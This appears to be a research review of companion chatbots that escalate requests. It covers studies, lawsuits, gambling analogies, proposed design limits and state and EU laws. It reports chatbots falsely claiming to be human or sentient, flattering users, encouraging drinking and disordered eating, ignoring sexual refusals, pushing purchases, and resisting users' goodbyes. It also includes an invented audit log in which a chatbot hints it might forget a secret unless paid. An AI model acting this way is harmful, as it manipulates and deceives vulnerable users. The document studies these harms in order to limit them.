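Some of the examples still resemble steps in a sequence. One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, because the user wanted to spend more time with it. Others said it kept making sexual advances after they refused. Ignoring a refusal is a simpler kind of pressure than the foot-in-the-door technique, because it doesn't require the user to have agreed to an earlier request.

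Zhang and colleagues also sorted harmful behaviour by who began it. The chatbot could start it and carry it out, start it and encourage the user to join in, help with something the user had started, or merely approve of it. They give examples of all four but don't report how common each one was, so the study cannot show whether Replika or its users did more to escalate the behaviour.

### Who goes first?

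The fullest records come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 such people, many of whom came from a support group. Most of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose assistant. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

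Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed would also be more likely to express affection and keep talking. Everyone in the study reported harm, so there were no equally long but harmless conversations for comparison.

In one of the logs, the user first asked for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, and the chatbot wrote one. The user pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot gave the project a much grander meaning by claiming that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

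In a follow-up study, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed some of these conversations to other models to separate the model's part from the user's. They gave each model the real conversation up to a certain message and scored its next reply, then repeated this with more of the earlier conversation included. Another 100 messages raised the rate of relational behaviours, such as declaring romantic affection, by about 6 percentage points. The increase held after accounting for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

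This is good evidence that a longer history can make a model more intimate even when the user's latest message is the same. It doesn't prove that the model drives the growing intimacy, because the added history also contains the user's growing involvement, and the model may be matching that. The researchers scored affection and delusion, not requests, so a model could become more affectionate without asking the user for anything.

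Newer models may show fewer relational behaviours. The original chatbots showed them in 67% of the sampled replies, and every model that was later given the same messages scored lower. But the researchers had picked conversations in which something harmful happened, so almost any second attempt would score lower. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 36% when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4 (11%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (27%) scored below that 36%, while Grok 4.20 (53%) scored above it.

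Ordinary companion users show a milder pattern. Nguyen and colleagues examined 114 Replika and Character.AI histories and found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63% of them. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. However, 62% of the signs were users either talking about their private lives or treating the chatbot as a real companion, which are intended uses of these apps. Only five histories contained a claim that the chatbot was uniquely able to meet the user's needs, and only five contained a statement that the user didn't need to talk to other people.

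The signs were also concentrated in a few people. Five histories contained 61% of the flagged messages, so an average across users would hide the cases that matter most. In one history, a woman called her companion, Lexa, a great comfort and said she would always love it, even though Lexa had encouraged her to seek support from people.

In other cases, the user proposes something harmful and the chatbot goes along with it. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested Replika with simulated users with particular mental health problems. When one described drinking every night to cope with flashbacks, Replika offered to help "keep this going". It also promised to help another stick to a punishing eating plan. Replies that changed the subject or set a boundary were rarely harmful, and no replies were harmful in the scenarios written for a user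 with anxiety.

Daniel could end up in a similar position without June requesting anything. If he says he wants to cancel dinner with friends and June tells him that sounds lovely, he has proposed the larger commitment himself, and her approval has removed a reason to reconsider.

### Requests for money

Zhang and colleagues report that Replika's chatbot has encouraged users to buy virtual outfits, subscribe, or upgrade to a more advanced type of relationship. They counted these messages as manipulation, a category that also included emotional blackmail and deception and made up only 1% of the excerpts users shared. The real proportion could be higher, because users have little reason to post a routine sales pitch.

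One exchange looks like a small foot-in-the-door sequence. A user who had just changed their Replika's outfit mentioned in passing that they didn't have enough coins for a necklace. Replika then asked for the necklace, and the user promised to try to make it work. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, compares AI companions to Tamagotchis, electronic pets that also got people to respond to a machine's apparent needs. A program has no use for a necklace, but a user who thinks of it as a gift may find the request harder to refuse than an ordinary advertisement.

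Companion apps can sell intimacy. Replika at first limited erotic role play to adults who paid for a subscription. Yet users who wanted only a friend, and some who were underage, reported sexual advances they had not invited. If a chatbot flirts with someone and the app then charges to continue, the flirting also advertises the paid service. The Reddit posts show the advances and the price, but not how often an advance led to a sale.

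Game-like features such as streaks can make an app harder to leave even if it requires nothing new from the user. Someone with a 60-day streak has more to lose by skipping a day than someone on day two, even though both only have to open the app once that day.

An offer could be especially effective at an emotional moment, such as just after Daniel tells June his secret. The farewell experiments come closest to testing this, but they measured extra conversation and didn't try to sell anything. They don't show whether someone who spends 98 seconds finding out what a chatbot was going to say would also pay $20.

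### What lawsuits allege

Court complaints describe the most serious cases, but they are one side's account. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, experienced it as a romantic partner and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Nguyen and colleagues cite the case as a reason to study overreliance, not as evidence of what caused Setzer's death.

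More cases followed against the makers of general assistants. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The letter shows that officials took the problem seriously, but it is not a finding that any company broke the law.

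Allegations about money are harder to connect to a chatbot's requests. The published account of the Gavalas lawsuit, for example, does not say that Gemini asked him to subscribe to the $250-a-month plan. He may have responded to an ordinary offer, or wanted a better model for his own reasons.

Complaints also quote the messages that best support the plaintiff. To find out whether the requests grew, a court or researcher would need the whole chat log, including the requests the user refused.

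### Users who benefit, and users who leave

Most of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study thought their AI romance was good for them overall. They said it made them feel understood, eased their anxiety and gave them confidence. Some learned to communicate better or became more willing to wait for a partner who would treat them well. One man's companion told him to take care and wear sunscreen, a request that benefits the user without hurting the operator.

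Some users also left without much trouble. A man who had used his companion to cope with exam stress lost interest once the exams were over. A woman who had turned to Character.AI after a breakup began spending more time with friends and deleted the app about two months later. Neither describes the chatbot trying to stop them, but these are their own accounts, and they may not have noticed or remembered every attempt to keep them talking.

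Not every user likes a plain goodbye. One woman who was angry with her companion told it that she was going to bed, and she became more upset when it simply replied "Goodnight". She apparently wanted it to notice that something was wrong, so a reply that would pass the farewell audit seemed cold to her. A chatbot can ask whether someone is all right without telling them that they may not leave, so users like her are a weak argument for clingy replies.

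Users can also set the pace from the start. The man with exam stress called his relationship "mostly one-sided" because he did most of the talking and told the chatbot what he wanted, including sex. Auditors who used only passive test accounts would miss escalation led by the user. If they used only accounts scripted to act eager, they could blame the app for escalation that the script had started.

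### What an audit of growing requests would record

A better audit would run several scripted users for weeks on the same app, including one who never brings up romance, money or secrecy and one who brings up all three. For each request, the researchers would record who brought up the subject, how large the request was, how the scripted user answered and what the app did next. People who had not seen the conversations could rate the size of each request from 1 to 10. An invented log might look like this:

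| Day | Request | Who raised the subject | Size | Answer | What the app did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A goodnight message | Chatbot | 2 | Yes | Thanked the user |
| 8 | Half an hour every night | Chatbot, citing the goodnight messages | 4 | No | Asked for ten minutes |
| 15 | A secret | User, after mentioning a bad childhood | 7 | Yes | Stored it in memory |
| 22 | A $20 subscription | Payment screen, after the user said they felt lonely | 5 | No | Chatbot said it might forget the secret |
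| 29 | Hiding the chatbot from a partner | Chatbot | 9 | No | Dropped the subject |

The log has to include payment screens and notifications, because the company can make requests outside the chat. It also has to include refusals, because an app that asks for less after a user refuses behaves very differently from one that repeats the request, even if the user ends up agreeing to the same thing in both cases.

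The script should choose yes or no at random. Researchers could then calculate how the app responds to agreement:

**Response to agreement = P(next request is larger | yes) − P(next request is larger | no)**

Suppose the next request is larger after 40% of agreements and 10% of refusals. This 30-percentage-point difference would show that agreeing leads the app to ask for more, because the answers were random and cannot reflect an agreeable personality. Finding out whether people accept the larger requests would still take an experiment with human participants.

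Researchers could use the same accounts to test whether manipulative replies to goodbyes become more common with use, which the farewell audit left open. They could say goodbye from 200 new Replika accounts and from 200 that had been used daily for five weeks, with the same final conversation in each. If 31% of the new accounts received a manipulative reply, as in the original audit, this comparison would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45% among the older ones.

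## Which design limits would interrupt a sequence?

The most dependable limits are probably ones that ordinary software can enforce, such as a spending cap. Limits that depend on the chatbot's judgment tend to weaken when users push back, and most users who are reminded that the chatbot isn't human already know it. No published trial seems to have tested any of these limits against a growing series of requests. The closest evidence comes from experiments on online gambling and from studies of how chatbots and their users behave.

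### Limits on requests

A companion app could record its requests and the user's answers. A separate model would have to pick out the requests, because many aren't phrased as questions. June should not be able to read the record, since a list of everything Daniel has agreed to would also help predict what he might agree to next.

The operator could limit how fast the chatbot's requests grow. Suppose each request for time can be at most 10% larger than the last. June would need 29 steps to get from two minutes a night to thirty, which takes only a month at one request a day. If requests can grow by only 10% a week, the same increase takes more than six months.

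A cap on the size of each step could even help the operator. Burger and Caputo's review of the low-ball technique found that a modest price rise could increase agreement, but found no sign that rises of half or more did. If the same holds for new requests, a cap would push the operator towards the steps most likely to increase agreement. The app would therefore also need a fixed limit on total use, such as an hour a day. Secrecy can't be measured this way, so it makes more sense to ban the chatbot from ever asking a user to hide something from a partner, friend or relative.

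Another rule could stop June from citing past agreement as a reason to agree again. This would interrupt the wish to be consistent and the feeling of being bound by a promise. The operator could put the rule in June's instructions and have a filter catch messages that combine a request with "you promised" or "you never let me down". The filter would probably miss "same time tonight?", which relies on the earlier promise without mentioning it. The rule would also need an exception for reminders that Daniel set up himself.

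When June is about to ask a lot of Daniel, a second model could review the message before June sends it. The reviewer would see a plain description, such as "asks the user to pay $20 a month", but not June's character or the history with Daniel. The main reason to hide the history is that, in the memory experiments, notes from past conversations often made models more agreeable. The reviewer also wouldn't talk to the user, so it couldn't give in to them. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of 18 chatbots on conversations about adolescent mental health, suggests that this matters. It found that when a teenager objected to a chatbot's limit, failure rates rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 8.8 points on emotional dependence.

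Not knowing the history also limits the reviewer, which can't tell that half an hour a night is fifteen times what June asked for last week. The software that holds the record would have to check for growth. Someone also has to write the plain description, and if June's own model does it, a phrase like "asks for a little more time" could hide a large request.

### Limits on memory

In the trials lasting days or weeks, memory did little to increase attachment, so removing it may not make Daniel less attached to June. But limiting memory would stop June from using what he has said to get something else from him.

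The simplest limit is an expiry date on each stored note. One user Guo and colleagues interviewed would have preferred that a companion not record a passing mood at all, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". Notes about a name or an allergy could last much longer. Expiry creates a problem in Daniel's case, because June's fourth request is for money to keep what he shared in the third week. A company that sells longer memory has a reason to make free memory short. To prevent this, the operator could offer the same expiry settings on every plan.

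Forgetting can also be dangerous. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) gives the example of a child who tells a companion about suicidal thoughts one evening. A chatbot that forgets this by the next day could miss a serious warning. The app could keep such information in a separate store and use it only to respond to danger, never to support the chatbot's requests to the user.

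Users could also edit what the app remembers. Three of Guo and colleagues' interviewees talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting memories, and another wanted the companion to ask before using them. An app could offer both, but Jarin and colleagues found gaps in memory pages and deletion, so an edit button is little use unless it covers everything the app stores.

Guo and colleagues' own proposal, called Reconsider, governs when a companion should bring up something it remembers. It is a set of instructions that tells the model to make five checks on each memory:

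1. **Validity:** Whose information is it, how old is it, and is it still true?
2. **Permission:** Does the user allow this use? If they have asked the companion not to mention something, hints are out too.
3. **Added value:** Would the reply be worse without it?
4. **Timing:** Is there a good reason to raise it now?
5. **Scope:** Does the memory support what the companion wants to conclude from it? One bad night does not define someone's personality.

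If a memory breaks one of these rules, its usefulness in other ways doesn't compensate. The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it directly, or first asks a question that doesn't reveal its content.

Bringing up Daniel's secret while selling him a subscription would fail the checks on permission and timing, because telling June something painful doesn't give June permission to use it in a sales pitch. The checks would help less with the goodnight promise. The stored note no longer includes the exception for nights away with his girlfriend, so the model cannot detect the error.

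Guo and colleagues tested Reconsider on 80 invented scenarios with five models, giving 400 pairs of replies. Two other language models judged each pair. The first chose the Reconsider reply in 36.5% of pairs and the ordinary reply in 21.3%. For the second, the figures were 50.8% and 28.0%. The gains were clear for DeepSeek and Gemini but not for GPT or Claude.

Reconsider helped in one pair of replies, where a user who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate finishing it. The ordinary reply brought up the sleeplessness and fear of failing again by suggesting the user put them aside, while the Reconsider reply just helped plan a relaxing evening. In another pair, Reconsider was too cautious. The user was losing sleep over "that thing", and the model refused to guess what it was, although it had information about two likely causes and could have asked which one the user meant.

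This is weak support for using the method against growing requests. No human users judged the replies, and the scenarios came from interviews about memory, not from attempts to sell or persuade. Some of the gain may also come from general advice in the prompt. When the researchers tested two of the models without the memory rules, the full prompt scored only 5.6 points higher with one judge and 7.5 with the other. They also point out that a prompt is not a barrier, because the model can still see everything it is supposed to ignore. To guarantee that June won't use the secret, an operator has to remove it before June's model writes the reply.

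### Limits on persona

Users have less reason to feel guilty about leaving a companion that never acts hurt when they go, and less reason to pull away from other people if it never claims to be the only one who understands them. The farewell experiments suggest that operators would lose little by removing displays of hurt, since these prolonged conversations only slightly and put people off the app. But the most effective tactic, hinting at something the user would miss, involves no display of hurt, so the rule should cover any attempt to prolong a conversation after the user says goodbye.

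Reducing relationship-seeking behaviour overall is harder to get right. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so an operator that made an extremely affectionate companion less warm could make people more attached to it. To lower attachment, the operator would have to reduce warmth well below that moderate level.

*CompanionSim* (2026) found that in 2,240 simulated conversations, human raters liked chatbots less, and had less confidence in their competence, when the chatbots showed companionship behaviours. This is some evidence against the worry operators may have that people will like a plainer chatbot less. However, the raters were judging simulated conversations, and someone who has chosen a companion app may want the behaviours that put the raters off.

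The limit also has to hold for the people who most need it. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when a teenager declined help from others. Prompt instructions that took account of the user's age cut this increase to 1.6 points. *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions* (Van der Velden, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, offers limited support for the same concern. The two models it tested used more tactics to retain users with vulnerable profiles but did not set firmer boundaries with them.

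The timing of limits also matters. One person whose chats Nguyen and colleagues studied complained to their companion, "I used to receive messages, gifts, flowers, and poems from you". Users who are already attached can experience a sudden safety update as rejection. An operator could avoid much of this by setting limits before a relationship begins and giving existing users notice of any change.

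### Leaving and seeing other people

A clean goodbye would be one short reply with no question and no hint of something more to say. The app would then stay silent until the user came back. A randomised gambling experiment gives some support for the silence. In *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026), people who opted out of direct messages from betting companies made fewer bets, spent less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms than the control group. Betting messages promote gambling, while June's might only ask how Daniel's day went, but both bring people back at a time the company chose. Notifications could be off by default.

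Letting users export their history would make it easier to switch to another app. To be useful, the export should include the character's instructions and stored notes as well as the chat log, in a form that other apps can read. An export would do little for someone who thinks a copy is not the same companion. Namvarpour and colleagues therefore call for emotional as well as technical support for leaving. A complete export also puts everything the user has confided in one file, which a controlling partner could find.

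Contact with other people reduces isolation and gives the user someone who might question the requests. A chatbot could support plans the user already has with others, without competing with them. Two trials give reasons to try this. In the trial with first-year students, texting a stranger reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. In the other, ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports that they were still slightly less lonely two weeks after they started using it again. Most of them used AI mainly for productivity, though, and some of their extra social contact came from asking other people for help with tasks.

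*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026) describes interviews about AI for people with cognitive impairments. Caregivers and professionals valued conversation limits and prompts to contact others, but users did not always welcome being interrupted, especially when AI was easier to reach than a person. A suggestion to call a friend could also hurt someone who has no friends.

### Spending caps and other stopping points

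A person can guard against escalating commitment by deciding before they start when they will stop. Staw thought people put more into a failing project to justify having chosen it, and someone who sets a limit on the first day has nothing to justify yet. Gambling companies have tried such limits on a large scale, with disappointing results.

Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring followed 4,328 new customers of an online casino in Finland for 90 days (*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, 2019). The site prompted some of them to set a deposit limit and left others to find the option themselves.

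| When the prompt appeared | Set a limit | Of those, later raised or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| During registration | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% | 29.2% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% | 39.0% |
| No prompt | 6.5% | 40.6% |

Asking early clearly made people more likely to set a limit, but the prompted customers lost about as much money as the others, perhaps partly because the limits were easy to change. When customers reached their limit, the site declined the deposit and showed them a link to change it. Any increase took seven days to take effect, yet around a third of those who set a limit still raised or removed it.

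Customers can also choose limits that are too high to matter. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran a trial with the betting company bet365, whose menu offered deposit limits as high as £100,000. Hiding the high options lowered the limits people chose by about 45%. Users would probably choose lower monthly caps if an app suggested $10, $20 and $30 than if its list went up to $500. Lower caps would not necessarily reduce spending, as the Finnish trial shows.

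Asking people to reflect on their reasons for setting a limit may not help. In another bet365 trial, the Behavioural Insights Team found that this kind of exercise made customers less likely to set one. Those who did set a limit chose lower ones, averaging about £2,440 compared with £3,021 in the control group, but this may be because the extra steps put off the less cautious customers.

Compulsory limits avoid the problem of low uptake. Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024), in *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, reviewed 55 studies and found that few people use voluntary tools, partly because they think the tools are meant for people who already have a problem. In one analysis of almost 50,000 gamblers, only 1.31% used them. Norway's national operator limits everyone's monthly losses. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based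 Data* surveyed 2,352 of the operator's customers and found that four-fifths approved of the limit and very few reported gambling elsewhere after reaching theirs. However, the heaviest gamblers may be the most likely to gamble elsewhere and the least likely to report it in a survey.

A cap on one companion app would not limit a second app. *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers* notes that Germany's monthly limit of €1,000 on sports-betting deposits applies across all licensed operators, whereas Belgium's weekly limit of €200 applies to each website separately. It also explains that companies resist strict caps because the caps could threaten the survival of an operator that earns much of its money from a few heavy spenders. A companion app company that relied on similar customers would have the same reason to object.

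Gambling trials are a better guide to how people use caps and breaks than to why someone keeps talking to June. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies that did not find enough evidence to call bonds with chatbots or robots a behavioural addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, also says the evidence doesn't establish dependency on a companion as a clinical disorder.

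### Would a waiting period help?

A delay between requests can help the person asking. In the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues, when the same person made both requests, waiting two days worked far better than asking again at once. A rule that June must wait two days before asking for anything else could therefore make Daniel more likely to agree.

A delay between the request and the decision would let Daniel think about it away from June. The app could show the price on a plain screen and wait 48 hours. Meanwhile, June would not mention it, the price would stay the same, and the offer would lapse unless Daniel came back to confirm it. He should not tell June his answer before the wait, because if he has already said yes to a character he likes, he will spend the two days feeling bound by his promise.

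The gambling evidence on pauses is mixed. Norway's operator randomly varied the length of a compulsory break that began after an hour of continuous play. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 15-minute break led people to stay away for disproportionately longer than a break of five minutes or 90 seconds. But once they returned, they bet as much as before. After the experiment, only a fraction of the effect remained, mainly among people who had been through many long breaks.

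Pauses can also make people want something more. *Breaks in Play*, a laboratory experiment with 141 students, found stronger cravings after longer breaks. Riley and colleagues describe a trial in which a seven-day exclusion from gambling sites instead reduced cravings, though it didn't change short-term gambling. A pause just after June has hinted at a surprise could, like the hint itself, make Daniel more eager to continue. A pause in the morning, when he isn't talking to June, seems less risky.

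In Norway, the screen that announced the break had a logout button, and people used it more often when the break was longer. The button is worth copying, because a pause may work best when it also offers an easy way to leave.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are useful to people who don't know it. Bue, who set out to meet "Big sis Billie", had been told that she was a real woman, and a clear statement that she wasn't might have stopped him. But most users of companion apps know they are talking to a chatbot. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that this knowledge does not prevent strong attachments. It may even encourage them, since people confide in a chatbot partly because it won't judge them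 or gossip. Namvarpour and colleagues also found teenagers who felt guilt and grief over companions they knew were artificial.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminding users that a chatbot isn't a person could also do harm. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel more alone after such a reminder. In the worst case, they say, a user might think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. The authors base these warnings on reasoning rather than a trial, and they call for research on when reminders help.

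The case for reminders is also indirect. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their human relationships, so making a chatbot seem less human might reduce those effects. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that people confided somewhat more in a chatbot with a human introduction, even when they knew it wasn't human. That suggests how the chatbot presents itself matters more than what the user knows. If so, removing June's claim to miss Daniel could do more good than keeping it and adding a reminder that June is an AI.

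Frequent messages also lose their effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of real-time risk warnings for chatbot users, cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. If a reminder appears every three hours, Daniel could soon start closing it without reading it.

A summary of what June has asked for might be more useful, because Daniel may not know the total. Once a month, the app could tell him that he has spent 14 hours and $20 and agreed to four requests. The gambling evidence is mixed here too. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review, found that people gambled less after personalised feedback and that pop-up messages led them to end more sessions early. But in the Norwegian experiment, telling players how much they had won or lost in the past day added nothing to the effect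 of the break.

### The five weeks with limits in place

Suppose June's operator had adopted all these limits before Daniel signed up, and he had chosen a monthly cap of $10.

| Week | Request | What the limits would do | How it could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A goodnight message | Record it and allow it | No need to get around anything |
| 2 | Half an hour a night | Block it, because the time has grown fifteenfold | Daniel enjoys the talks and stays without being asked |
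| 3 | A secret | Send it to the reviewer; if Daniel shares one anyway, bar June from using it in later requests | June asks a gentle question that doesn't look like a request for a secret |
| 4 | $20 a month | Refuse it under the cap; if Daniel raises the cap, wait 48 hours and keep June out of the sale | Daniel raises the cap and confirms two days later |
| 5 | Hiding June from his girlfriend | Block it under the ban on secrecy | Daniel suggests it himself and June agrees |

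The limits would be firmest in the second and fifth weeks, where the rules are simple. The last column mostly covers things Daniel might do on his own initiative. Limits on requests can't prevent those, and it isn't clear that they should. But if Daniel proposed keeping June secret in the fifth week, the persona rules could still lead June to decline to encourage him, as a friend might.

### When small steps are good for people

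The main objection to these limits is that small steps are an ordinary way to help someone. A therapist may ask a patient who fears spiders to look at a photograph of one, then to stand near one in a glass tank. Running plans and language courses start with a few minutes and build up. A coach who couldn't mention last week's promise would do the job poorly, and a ceiling of 10% a week could hold back an eager learner.

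Continuity and warmth have benefits too. Guo and colleagues' interviewees felt cared for when a companion remembered the right things. In research by De Freitas and colleagues, described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, a friendly, caring chatbot made users feel more heard, and feeling heard explained their drop in loneliness. Limits that made June cold could take these benefits away from people who have little other company.

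The history effect can't separate good sequences from bad ones. Someone who has run five kilometres is more likely to agree to run ten than someone who has never run, and training is meant to have that effect. A better test would start with whose goals the steps serve. When Daniel signs up, he could write down what he wants from June, such as company in the evenings or practice at talking about his feelings. June could then remind him of those goals and suggest steps towards them, but it couldn't add new ones. By this standard, a request to talk for longer might pass, while the subscription would need a closer look because the operator profits from it. A request to hide June from his girlfriend wouldn't pass, because it serves none of the goals he wrote down.

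The next part of the test is whether he would accept the same arrangement if he were starting today. The app could ask him this every month, on a screen without June that lists everything he currently gives. Anything he didn't renew would end. For therapy, the question has to be about the goal, because a patient who might have refused on the first day to go near a spider would have said yes to losing the fear.

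An operator or researcher could check whether a whole product passes by showing the list to a random half of its users:

**Effect of a fresh choice = P(cut back | shown the list) − P(cut back | not shown)**

If 30% of users who see the list cut back, compared with 10% of those who don't, then about one user in five was giving more than they would choose to if they saw the total. This share should be close to zero for a language course whose learners mostly want to continue, and it might be for a companion app that people use happily for two hours a day.

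A sequence that has changed what someone wants could still pass this test. After months with June, Daniel might sincerely say that he would do it all again, even though he no longer sees his friends. It would help to look at his life outside the app as well, using the criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI use can disempower people. The study does not treat heavy use as dependence in itself. It distinguishes someone who relies on the AI alone from someone who also talks to friends, sees a therapist and can manage when the AI is unavailable. If Daniel's evenings with June make it easier for him to talk to his girlfriend, the small steps are probably helping him, even if there are many of them.

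## What do laws require of companion chatbots?

Most laws on companion chatbots require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond when someone mentions suicide. These rules do little to stop a chatbot from making a series of growing requests. Newer rules for under-18s would ban some individual steps, such as encouraging a child to keep the chatbot secret. A European proposal also covers dependence that builds up over many harmless messages, but it is not yet law.

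### Disclosure, reminders and crisis protocols

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that 12 US states had passed by September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

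All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten also give minors extra protection, generally by requiring "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for longer use. Connecticut goes further and forbids a company to offer minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

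The two best-known laws differ most in whom they remind and who can sue:

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Disclosure | At the start of an interaction, at most once a day | When a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and always for known minors |
| Timed reminder | At least every three hours, for all users | At least every three hours, for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
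| Crisis protocol | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | Prevent content about suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help |
| Who can sue | The state attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |

Penalties under New York's AI companion law go to a suicide prevention fund, according to *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* describes the law's notices as a way to interrupt extended use.

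A three-hour reminder would not interrupt Daniel's sequence of requests, because he talks to June for half an hour a night, however many months the relationship lasts. Many heavier users would not reach it either. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) cites a court filing that puts average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day. The timer measures a single conversation, so it can miss a sequence of requests spread over many short ones.

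A chatbot can also contradict the disclosure shown beside it. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips reported asking several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Nastia said it was "fully flesh and blood", and others on Character.AI and Kindroid also said they were human. These replies do not prove that the companies broke an American law, since Phillips works in Britain and an operator may be able to comply with a label elsewhere on the screen. Washington's law will go furthest, because it requires operators to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

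California added another law, SB 1119, in September 2026. According to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, it requires developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. An auditor could uncover growing requests, but only by following test accounts for weeks.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

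New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a much more detailed law, S9051B, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve kinds of feature that operators may not provide to minors. A chatbot has an unsafe feature if at any point it does one of the following:

1. Suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel human emotions.
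2. States or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them.
3. Presents something as its own opinion or makes an emotional appeal.
4. Flatters the user or is sycophantic.
5. Raises the user's emotions without being asked.
6. Uses personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago.
7. Deceives minors about being a machine without feelings.
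8. Simulates companionship in some other way that the attorney general has banned by regulation.
9. Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encourages the user to keep the chatbot secret, to self-isolate or to avoid help from professionals or appropriate adults.
11. Puts engagement ahead of its own safety limits.
12. Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material.

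The sixth item, on memory, bars the chatbot from using "information concerning the user's mental or physical health or well-being" or "matters personal to the user" if that information was "acquired from the user more than twelve hours previously" or "in any previous user session".

Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, points out that the rule restricts using the information but not storing it, and that the law does not define a session. If closing the app ends a session, a chatbot might have to ignore something a child told it ten minutes earlier. The memory rule also has no exception for safety. Brinsa repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier remark to warn the child.

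The law covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, which includes general assistants as well as companion apps. It exempts tools that can only discuss a narrow purpose, such as customer service. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. An earlier version let individuals sue for punitive damages. The Business Council of New York State opposed this in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

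These restrictions can also affect adults, because an operator may provide the twelve features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. Operators can rely on a user's word only when the user claims to be under 18, so typing "I'm 34" is not enough. If June's operator never checked Daniel's age, it would have to treat him as a minor.

S9051B bans many of the things that might make a series of growing requests effective. The law applies whether or not the requests grow, and a single message may be enough to break it. But it might be legal for a chatbot to ask a teenager for ten minutes of conversation one day, fifteen the next and an hour by the end of the month, always in a neutral tone, unless the teenager's earlier answers counted as "matters personal to the user".

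### Manipulation and dependence in European law

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative practices against both adults and children since 2 February 2025. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to the point of materially distorting someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

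The condition about the decision closely resembles the history effect, so a regulator would need some evidence of what Daniel would have done without June's first four requests. The regulator could not get this evidence from chat logs alone, but might get it from an operator's own randomised experiments.

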